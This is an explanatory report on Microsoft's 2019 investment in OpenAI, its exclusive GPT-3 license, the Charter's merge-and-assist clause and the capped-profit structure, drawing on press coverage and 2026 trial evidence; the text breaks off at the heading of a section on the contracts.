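# Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, the exclusive GPT-3 license, and the dispute they caused

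## OpenAI's mission, charter and finances before the Microsoft deal

OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it and became its exclusive cloud provider. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Around the end of 2020 a group of senior staff left and went on to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who managed its safety and policy work, were at the center of the group. Seven of Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Journalists have since reported that members of the group objected to what OpenAI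 had promised Microsoft. The main figures on Microsoft's side are Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

The quarrel makes little sense without the promises OpenAI had already made, in public and in its contracts, before Microsoft's money arrived.

### A nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, with the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders made it a nonprofit because, they argued, researchers with no investors to repay could choose their work for its effect on people. They also argued that if human-level AI ever came within reach, the world would have a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They encouraged staff to publish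 and promised to share any patents.

The laboratory's co-chairs were Elon Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and later OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, directed research.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe their legal duties to its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose included seeking to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The words "when applicable" gave the directors considerable discretion. Outsiders had little means of holding them to that purpose, since typically only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties.

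The founders announced $1 billion in commitments and expected to spend a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged the bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless," in an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company. In the same email, he offered to cover whatever others did not give. He later testified that he gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Total cash donations fell far short of $1 billion; OpenAI (2024) put them at $137 million in a December 2024 post about its corporate structure. Amazon also gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, while Google and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, each gave $50 million or more, exceeding the amount Musk said he gave in cash.

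### Why donations stopped being enough

OpenAI's founders at first thought that progress would depend mainly on good ideas from top researchers, but they changed their minds in 2017. Altman testified in May 2026 that the change came from the success of OpenAI's software at the video game Dota 2 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The software learned by trial and error, so more computers gave it more practice. The founders began to calculate how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) they might need for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine able to do most human work), and estimated that it would cost billions of dollars a year.

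OpenAI's competitors had an advantage in computing costs. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that many corporate AI laboratories belong to companies with large cloud businesses and so do not pay market rates for server time. Talent was also expensive, and OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

In late 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and the others refused. Altman testified that Musk then stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman and Brockman raised roughly another $50 million from charitable donors, far less than they thought they needed.

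Much of this account comes from OpenAI and Altman, who gave it while defending themselves against Musk's accusation that they had betrayed the charity. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk's own words support their account on the central point. In December 2018 he wrote to OpenAI, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

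It is less certain that only investors could supply the billions. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, noted that Stanford had raised $3 billion as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. That figure fits OpenAI in 2026 better than in 2019, when, by its own later account, it thought it needed about $10 billion. Still, $10 billion is about seventy times the cash OpenAI had raised from donors.

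### The Charter and its merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018 (on April 9, according to Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust*, 2021). OpenAI defined its mission there as ensuring that AGI, or "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," benefits all of humanity. It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and committed to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power." It also said that it would need "substantial resources" and that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. The Charter therefore did not rule out raising large sums or keeping a model private.

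The most unusual passage concerns rivals. OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI would turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." Two laboratories running neck and neck each have a reason to skimp on testing, because the other may not wait. If one of them drops out and helps the other, the leader can afford to slow down. OpenAI therefore promised, under certain conditions, to be the one that drops out. The wording repays a slow reading:

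- "A value-aligned, safety-conscious project." Only a rival of this sort would qualify. OpenAI did not specify whose values it meant, how much caution was enough, or who would judge. A board reluctant to give up could simply find the rival too careless.
- "Comes close to building AGI before we do." OpenAI offered a typical trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." That is a forecast, and OpenAI did not settle whose forecast would count. It wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this one, which makes the figure an illustration. There is a practical difficulty as well, since laboratories keep their best work secret and OpenAI might not know how close a rival was.
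- "Stop competing with." Hua and Belfield observe that keeping this promise could require a company to "effectively shut down or fundamentally change" its business. OpenAI did not say whether it would stop research, stop selling products, or both.
- "Start assisting." Help could mean staff, research results or computers. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements," so the rival would have to consent. Two competitors agreeing that one will stop competing may also run into competition law. Hua and Belfield, who analyze the clause under European Union rules, think careful drafting could reduce that risk.

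In its March 2019 announcement of the for-profit company, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received less or nothing. The word "merge" does not appear in the Charter. In this report, "the merge-and-assist clause" refers to the two texts together.

In neither text did OpenAI address what would happen if an outside company had a claim on its technology, or a contractual power to block a merger. With such a partner, OpenAI could decide to step aside and still be unable to hand over everything the other project needed. In 2018 this was a hypothetical gap, because OpenAI had no investors. (The promise itself has since faded from view. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat it, and wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts." Euronews (2026) took this to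 mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.)

### The capped-profit company

Microsoft heard about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm about a year before the public did. In March 2018, Scott wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans," GeekWire reported from court records. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a share in any profits, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Most of the staff, around 100 people in all, moved into it.

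The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Its eight members at the time were three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That rule would presumably have covered a decision to merge with a rival at investors' expense.

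Investors and employees also signed documents that put the mission first. The operating agreement, which Lawfare quotes, states that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." The Charter, until then a public statement, now had a place in contracts, and anyone who invested in OpenAI LP had accepted in writing that the merge-and-assist clause might one day cost them their returns.

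OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A $10 million stake, the figure TechCrunch used to explain the scheme, could therefore return at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, but if it earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

OpenAI later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and take dangerous risks in doing so. But a cap of 100 times the investment is very high. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together collect more than $10 billion before any excess from their stakes reached the nonprofit. Below the cap, they had much the same financial interest in growth as investors in any other startup. OpenAI replied that if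 it succeeded in building AGI, the technology would be worth vastly more than all the caps combined. It negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and when Kahn asked about its cap in July 2019, OpenAI declined to disclose it.

When it announced the new company, OpenAI described its work as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products." It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It held that position for about a year. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. Critics call this sort of change mission drift, in which an organization's conduct gradually moves away from its stated purpose, usually under financial pressure. OpenAI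 maintains that it changed its words and methods but kept the same goal.

### What a cloud provider supplies, and what an exclusive license is

The first round covered roughly a hundredth of the $10 billion that OpenAI thought it needed, and much of the $10 billion would go on computing power. Cloud providers own data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, and rent out the machines over the internet. Customers pay for the hours they use instead of paying to build their own. Most customers can change providers with some trouble. But training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, wired together so tightly that they can work on one task for weeks, and few companies can supply that. A laboratory may then become compute dependent, meaning that it relies on an outside supplier for computing power that it can't do without or easily get elsewhere. An exclusive cloud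 contract increases this dependence because the laboratory also gives up the right to use other providers.

A license is permission to use something that somebody else owns. Under an ordinary license, the owner can keep using it and sell the same permission to others, as a software company does with each copy of a program. Under an exclusive license, the owner promises not to give that permission to anyone else. Depending on the contract, the owner may also have to stop using it, so these agreements usually state which rights the owner keeps.

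The scope of a license matters a great deal for language models. A customer can send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. Or it can obtain the model itself, meaning the code and the billions of learned numbers that make it work, which it can then alter and build into its own products. A developer can sell the first kind of access to thousands of customers and reserve the second for a single company.

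The main events up to early 2021 were these:

- December 11, 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the board.
- April 9, 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- March 11, 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit company.
- July 22, 2019: Microsoft and OpenAI announce the $1 billion investment and the cloud agreement.
- June 2020: OpenAI launches its first commercial product, an online service that gives customers access to GPT-3.
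- September 22, 2020: Microsoft announces its exclusive license to GPT-3.
- Around the end of 2020 and into early 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.

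## What Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2019 and 2020

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on July 22, 2019. Brockman wrote a short post for OpenAI's website, and Microsoft issued a press release with statements from Altman and Nadella. Neither company published the contracts. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the public first saw a 36-page agreement from 2019 when it became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Until then, outsiders had only the announcements and what executives told journalists.

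OpenAI needed to attract researchers in a tight job market, and Microsoft was competing with Google and Amazon for cloud customers. The New York Times called the deal partly a way for both companies to promote themselves, in a story that also ran in The Irish Times as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*. The announcements are therefore good evidence of what the companies were willing to promise in public, but much weaker evidence of their promises to each other. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, told GeekWire that the alliance looked like "a marriage made in heaven," but that "God is in the details."

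### The $1 billion

Microsoft invested in OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune. Neither company announced the size of the stake. Brockman told Kahn by email that it was "significant but not majority," and that Microsoft had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. Neither announcement mentioned the board seat or any power to block OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft's approval rights over major transactions became public at the 2026 trial, GeekWire reported.

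Accounts differ on whether Microsoft paid the whole $1 billion in cash. Some observers immediately suspected that much of it would be Azure credits. Brockman replied on the forum Hacker News that it was a "cash investment," according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019). A company spokesperson told GeekWire that none of it was in Azure credits but declined to give specifics. Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman said the same at a conference that October. But a year later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) described the investment as a split between cash and credits.

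Cash seems likelier. Altman and Brockman knew the contract and went on the record, while MIT Technology Review gave no source for the split. (Both men did have a reason to prefer the word, since a laboratory that takes its funding in vouchers looks like a captive customer.)

Altman told The New York Times that most of the $1 billion would go on computing power, and under the contract Microsoft would eventually become OpenAI's only source of it. This makes the distinction between cash and credits less important. OpenAI could pay salaries with cash but not with credits, but its spending on computing would go back to Azure either way. Beyond Altman's "most," none of the executives said how much of the billion they expected to return to Microsoft.

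Any profit Microsoft makes on cloud services sold to OpenAI reduces the net cost of its stake. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI spends $700 million of the $1 billion investment on Azure, and Microsoft spends $400 million on machines and electricity to supply the service. Microsoft makes a $300 million profit on the service, so its stake costs a net $700 million. Its cloud business can also report $700 million in sales to a well-known customer.

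Nadella also said that Microsoft might pay the $1 billion in stages, over a decade or more. Spread evenly over ten years, that would have given OpenAI $100 million a year, less than a quarter of what its main rival was spending. SiliconANGLE noted that this rival, DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, spent $440 million in 2017. In October 2019, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. The announcements did not bar OpenAI from seeking other investors.

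### Azure as the only supplier

Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that Microsoft would become "our exclusive cloud provider." Microsoft (2019) called the deal an "exclusive computing partnership" in its headline and listed among the terms that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. The change was to be gradual. In October, Brockman told an audience that OpenAI would run its AI projects "exclusively" on Azure.

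OpenAI had used Azure since 2016, but it had also rented computing from Google and Amazon. For its Dota 2 software, it spent millions of dollars on access to tens of thousands of chips from cloud providers like these. With the 2019 agreement, OpenAI gave up the ability to move its work when a supplier raised prices or fell behind on hardware.

OpenAI promised to use only Microsoft's cloud, but the companies did not announce any promise that Microsoft would turn away other laboratories or stop competing with OpenAI in research. Microsoft already had a large research division, which Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, cited in comments to Kahn questioning the deal.

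In exchange, OpenAI got money and a say in the design of the machines. The companies said they would jointly build new supercomputing technology inside Azure. In an emailed statement to Bloomberg, Brockman said OpenAI chose Microsoft because of Azure's "supercomputing roadmap." Roughly, OpenAI would try to train a model larger than the existing machines could comfortably handle, Microsoft's engineers would find out what broke and build something better, and OpenAI would then try a still larger model. Microsoft could sell each improvement to its other customers. Nadella described this as a "tight feedback cycle" between the pursuit of AGI and Microsoft's core business, which he called "building the world's computer." The New York Times expected the work to extend to new chips designed for training AI.

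In May 2020, less than a year after investing in OpenAI, Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. The machine also made it harder for OpenAI to switch to another provider, such as Google, because it was designed around OpenAI's needs and OpenAI could not have taken it out of Microsoft's data center.

The companies also promised that the platform would "adhere to the two companies' shared principles on ethics and trust," which Microsoft presented as a critical reason for the partnership. They did not explain what would happen if they later disagreed about those principles.

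### Technology short of AGI

Under the last of the announced terms, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," and Microsoft would be its "preferred partner" for commercializing them. Brockman explained this choice in the July post by saying that OpenAI's increasingly powerful systems needed a lot of capital for computing. The obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, he wrote, "but that would mean changing our focus."

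Neither company explained what "preferred partner" meant. The term could have meant that Microsoft had a right to match any rival's offer, that it would see new technology first, or only that the two companies expected to do business together.

The companies also described the scope differently. In OpenAI's post, Brockman limited it to "pre-AGI" technologies, while Microsoft's press release referred to "new AI technologies" without mentioning the limit. The word "pre-AGI" was the only indication in the original announcements that Microsoft's license excluded AGI.

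An investor with commercial rights to AGI would have been hard to square with OpenAI's mission. Excluding AGI from the deal let OpenAI maintain that it was selling early, less important inventions to pay for the one that mattered, which it would keep for humanity. But the July announcements defined AGI loosely and didn't say who would decide when a system qualified. In the post, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level," and more fields than any one person. The Charter's test is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so a system could meet one definition and not the other. The contract, as revealed in 2026, used the Charter's wording almost exactly. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the companies rewrote the exclusion more than once before apparently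 dropping it in April 2026, when Microsoft's license also became non-exclusive.

In the short run, Microsoft lost very little from the exclusion, because everything OpenAI was likely to sell was pre-AGI. The New York Times reported that most experts in 2019 thought AGI was at least decades away, and even Altman admitted that OpenAI might never get there.

Two days after the announcement, Kahn published Brockman's answer to the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its founding philosophy. Brockman saw no contradiction and said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular invention. He said the licenses were meant to fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would not license a pre-AGI technology if doing so ran against its mission. In October, he similarly said that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its products if OpenAI chose to license it.

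If Brockman described the contract accurately, this is a substantial safeguard. OpenAI's board could look at each new model, decide that it was too dangerous to sell, and withhold it, and Microsoft would have no grounds for complaint. His description also fits the word "some" in the July post. Even so, the defense has weak points. By his own account, OpenAI meant to pay for its computers through licensing rather than by building a product, so each refusal would lose it income it badly needed, and it might not be able to afford to refuse. Brockman also discussed only the decision to grant a license, not whether OpenAI could take one back if a model later proved more dangerous than it had seemed, or if OpenAI wanted to step aside for a rival under its merge-and-assist clause. And nobody outside the two companies could check his description against the contract.

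### The license to GPT-3

OpenAI used the option fourteen months later, by which time it had built a product after all. In June 2020 it began offering developers access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's over the internet.

On September 22, 2020, both companies published posts about the new license, with different emphases. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services," as part of the partnership from the year before. The rest of the short post was about the API. OpenAI said that tens of thousands of people had applied for it, that the deal had "no impact" on access, and that existing and future users could go on building applications as usual. OpenAI did not use the word "exclusive" in the post.

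Scott, writing for Microsoft, used the phrase "exclusively license" in his headline. He wrote that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to develop AI products for its customers and that OpenAI would continue to offer GPT-3 through its own API, which ran on Azure. He also called the deal an opportunity to expand Microsoft's platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology" and said the company wanted the platform to be available to everyone, including hobbyists.

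Scott offered to democratize the technology by letting everyone use it through Microsoft's and OpenAI's services, but Microsoft's license to the model itself was exclusive. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the license gave the company unique access to GPT-3's underlying code, according to Statt's *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI’s groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*. MIT Technology Review wrote that only Microsoft could "embed, repurpose, and modify the model as it pleases." Reporters generally wrote of the "code," but Microsoft must also have received GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), because the code does little without them.

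Embedding the model means building it into a program such as Word or Teams, whose users may never know they are using GPT-3. Modifying it means changing its parameters, for instance by training it further on specialized text. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and OpenAI later introduced Copilot, a tool for programmers that ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3.

The scope of the license was otherwise hard to determine. Five days after the announcement, CNN (2020) still found it unclear how much exclusivity Microsoft had obtained, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms. They did not announce a price, an end date, or whether the license would extend to GPT-3's successors. The Next Web's *Microsoft gets exclusive licensing access to GPT-3 to use in its products* (2020) asked Microsoft whether it would sell access to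 the model through its own API, which would in effect compete with OpenAI's. The phrase "for their own products and services" turned out to cover such sales, and Microsoft eventually offered its cloud customers direct access to GPT-3 in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*.

### One startup before and after the license

OthersideAI was a startup that built software on GPT-3 to automate writing email. Its position shows what the license changed for a company other than Microsoft or OpenAI.

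Before September 22, 2020, OthersideAI could use the API if OpenAI had admitted it to the limited test, which had a waiting list. OthersideAI's software could send GPT-3 a customer's rough notes and get back a finished email. OpenAI's new price list included a plan at $100 a month for 2 million tokens, according to The Next Web. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. If the notes and finished email total 400 tokens, that plan covers 5,000 emails a month, at two cents each. OthersideAI could also adapt GPT-3 using OpenAI's tools.

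A company using OpenAI's API could not download GPT-3, run it on its own computers or on Amazon's, or change the parameters directly. Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* pointed out that OpenAI had never shared the code with the public. These limits and the price were the same the day after the license was announced.

| | OthersideAI before | OthersideAI after | Microsoft after |
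| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send text to GPT-3 and get text back | Yes, for a fee | Yes, for a fee | Yes |
| Run GPT-3 on computers of its choice | No | No | Yes |
| Change the model itself | No | No | Yes |
| Obtain the model later, by license or public release | Possible, if OpenAI agreed | Apparently not, while exclusivity lasted | Already had it |

Only the last row shows a loss for the startup. Before the license, OthersideAI could have asked OpenAI for a copy of the model or waited for OpenAI to publish it. Waiting was realistic because OpenAI had published GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. It withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, found "no strong evidence of misuse," and released it that November for anyone to download. A free download of GPT-3 would have made Microsoft's exclusive license worthless. The terms were secret, but based on what an exclusive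 license ordinarily means, OpenAI presumably could no longer publish the model.

The value of this to a small company is debatable. According to Vice, one of OpenAI's main reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API was that it believed only large companies could use the model itself effectively. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it needed far more expensive machines to run. Microsoft's cloud competitors could have used a copy most easily, and The Next Web concluded that Amazon and Google would probably not offer tools based on GPT-3.

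OthersideAI expected no major changes to its access, but its co-founder Miles Feldstein predicted in Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* (2020) that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a competing tool. His company would then be paying by the token for a service on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft could rebuild the model to suit its own email program.

### The reaction

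Musk, who had left OpenAI's board two and a half years earlier, responded on Twitter that Thursday. "This does seem like the opposite of open," he wrote. "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." The remark became the best-known criticism of the license. Musk does not seem to have taken the matter up with Microsoft, however. Nadella testified in 2026 that Musk had never contacted him to object to the 2019 investment or to the GPT-3 license, although each had the other's phone number, GeekWire reported. (One of Microsoft's lawyers drew out this testimony to weaken Musk's case. It bears on how seriously Musk took the issue at the time, and hardly at all on whether he was right.)

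MIT Technology Review made the more developed argument, writing that OpenAI was "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." It argued that the most advanced AI takes so much computing that only the wealthiest companies can pay for it, which lets them shape the research and control the results. Public funding for university laboratories could in principle offset this, but the US government had struggled to organize it. OpenAI had looked like a way to do advanced research without corporate or government money, but no longer did after the license. The magazine also reported that in the months after Microsoft's investment, Altman had begun to stress in internal messages that OpenAI needed to commercialize its technology to keep its work going. The magazine expected GPT-3 to be only the first model that OpenAI would license exclusively to Microsoft.

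The record gives less support to the suspicion, common in 2019 according to the article, that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to keep open the chance of licensing it. OpenAI released the full model four months after the Microsoft deal, when it already had a preferred partner to sell it to. If OpenAI had such a plan, it did not carry it out until GPT-3.

Etzioni told GeekWire that OpenAI should call itself "ClosedAI" because it was effectively a for-profit company. Many others made the same joke.

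In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Kelly Sims told Vice that "nothing changes for our current or future users," who could still build products on GPT-3. Alan Walton, chief technology officer of Latitude, an entertainment software company and OpenAI customer, told Tech Brew that the day of the announcement had been a "normal Tuesday." But Jay Alammar, an engineer who wrote widely read explanations of language models, thought some startups would have to adapt and ration their use of GPT-3.

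OpenAI's reply was accurate as far as anyone could tell, but it did not answer the complaint. Musk and MIT Technology Review had objected to who held the model and who would profit from it, and OpenAI responded about service to existing customers. OpenAI could also still grant, price or withdraw that service, which ran on Microsoft's machines.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended the deal against its critics. He told GeekWire that OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had become more commercial because it had to compete with corporate laboratories. He also said that Microsoft was better equipped to license software, and that GPT-3 was existing technology on a larger scale rather than a fundamental advance.

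If Domingos was right, the license was worth less than both sides supposed, because it did not stop another company from training a similar model. Estimates of the cost of training GPT-3 ran from $4.6 million to $12 million, according to InfoQ, which was a lot for a startup or a university department but very little for a company with its own cloud. Tech Brew expected Amazon and Google to announce competing models, perhaps within the year. Alammar thought the big cloud companies would not leave the technology entirely to OpenAI because its potential was too unpredictable. Etzioni also foresaw "an even more vigorous mine-is-bigger-than-yours model arms race."

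## What court documents reveal about the bargain

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024, and Microsoft was later added as a defendant. The lawsuit required all of them to hand over emails, slide decks and contracts, and their executives to testify under oath. In early 2026 GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents, many of them newly public, and reconstructed how Microsoft and OpenAI had bargained since 2015. More documents became public during the trial that spring. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), issued by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m.

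Musk's lawyers chose the pretrial documents to support his case, as GeekWire noted. They had no reason to include an email in which a Microsoft executive defended OpenAI's mission or turned down an advantage. The judge also let the parties keep some material sealed, and the prices are missing from the public version of at least one important email. Still, people wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, with no jury in mind, so the emails are better evidence of motive than what the same people said in court in 2026.

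### Computing in exchange for publicity

The day after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. He had noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, Amazon's contract gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for a commitment of $10 million. OpenAI probably used little of it. It later valued Amazon's credits and discounts at only $1.8 million, and the contract was up for renewal in September 2016.

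Altman took the chance to switch from Amazon, telling Musk in late August that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially on marketing. In an email described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk wrote that "gifts are only as good as the T&C" (terms and conditions) and agreed to the change on the condition that Microsoft not use the gift in its marketing.

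But Microsoft wanted publicity. Its staff predicted in the slide deck that OpenAI would lend a "halo effect" to Azure's new service renting out GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. In the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a January ruling on which claims could go to trial, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Microsoft supplied discounted computing in exchange for OpenAI naming it as a sponsor. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Nadella testified the arrangement was a loss leader, a product sold below cost to bring in customers.

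In June 2017 Musk made a larger request, asking Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs so that OpenAI could train software to beat the best human teams at Dota 2. Altman sent a formal pitch in August. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, worked out the cost and told Nadella that it "frankly makes it a non-starter." He agreed that Altman's and Musk's names would help Azure, and that such a large order would help Microsoft buy hardware at scale. "But I won't take a complete bath to do it," he wrote. His figures are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss he expected.

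Google took the Dota 2 work instead. (Microsoft had apparently supported an earlier stage of it. After an OpenAI bot beat a professional player, Musk thanked Nadella by email and promised to tell people about Microsoft's help, according to The American Bazaar.)

By January 2018, Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was in trouble. Brett Tanzer, the Microsoft executive who dealt with OpenAI, told Altman that he could hardly find anyone at the company to sponsor a larger deal. OpenAI's people had been seen near Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and seeing no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, had proposed joint research on AI that extends human abilities but sensed little interest.

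Scott's complaint explains the most about the later deal. OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs," he wrote, "which isn't interesting for us at all." OpenAI wanted machines in exchange for good publicity, which it could have offered any cloud company. Scott worried mainly that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would go to Amazon and speak badly of Azure as it left.

OpenAI had other possible backers in this period. Musk wanted to attach it to his car company, Tesla. Brockman testified that this would have brought a budget of a billion dollars a year, but that the work would have had to be secret (Lopatto and Field, 2026). More donations may also have been available. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, reported that Altman had told her about Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it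 does the most good). By this account, Karnofsky was annoyed by the for-profit idea and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Zilis was relaying Altman's description of Karnofsky's position and gave no amount, so her report shows at most that the founders had not exhausted their donors.

In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture that would sell AI training hardware and services. In response, Scott asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back." A senior Microsoft executive was thus describing mission drift at OpenAI sixteen months before Microsoft invested.

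### Why Microsoft changed its mind

The main change in between was in Microsoft's view of Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had studied the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's own, and had become "very, very worried." The email is somewhat stronger evidence than the rest because it first became public in the antitrust case against Google, rather than through Musk's lawyers.

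Nadella forwarded it to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this." He added that it showed why Microsoft would have to make sure its infrastructure engineers delivered. He seems to have wanted OpenAI both for its research and as a customer demanding enough to force Azure to improve.

The second hope largely came true. According to Digital Today, Scott testified that the first supercomputer Microsoft built with OpenAI connected 10,000 GPUs over about six months. Nadella said the work taught Microsoft how to build such machines. Two years earlier, when it stood to gain only publicity, Microsoft had turned down a request on a similar scale.

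Gates disagreed with the plan. Nadella said in his deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own." His objection was reasonable because money spent on OpenAI would strengthen a company Microsoft did not own. Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

At the trial Nadella acknowledged that this choice left Microsoft's own AI teams without scarce machines, because the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI." Microsoft depended on OpenAI for ideas, although it could in principle develop its own, as Gates wanted. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for machines it had no money to buy.

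Nadella also told jurors that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). He had an interest in saying so, since the claim makes Microsoft look like a rescuer. If true, it also means OpenAI was negotiating from a weak position.

On July 14, 2019, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies, so she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." She added that, in any case, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure if OpenAI succeeded.

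That second remark points to a gap in the capped-profit design. OpenAI had limited what an investor could earn on its investment, but not what the same company could earn by renting computers to OpenAI or building OpenAI's models into its own products. A venture fund has no such second source of income, so the cap limited everything it could earn from OpenAI. Quartz reported that Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, later put Microsoft's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI at roughly $9.5 billion.

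### What the contracts contained

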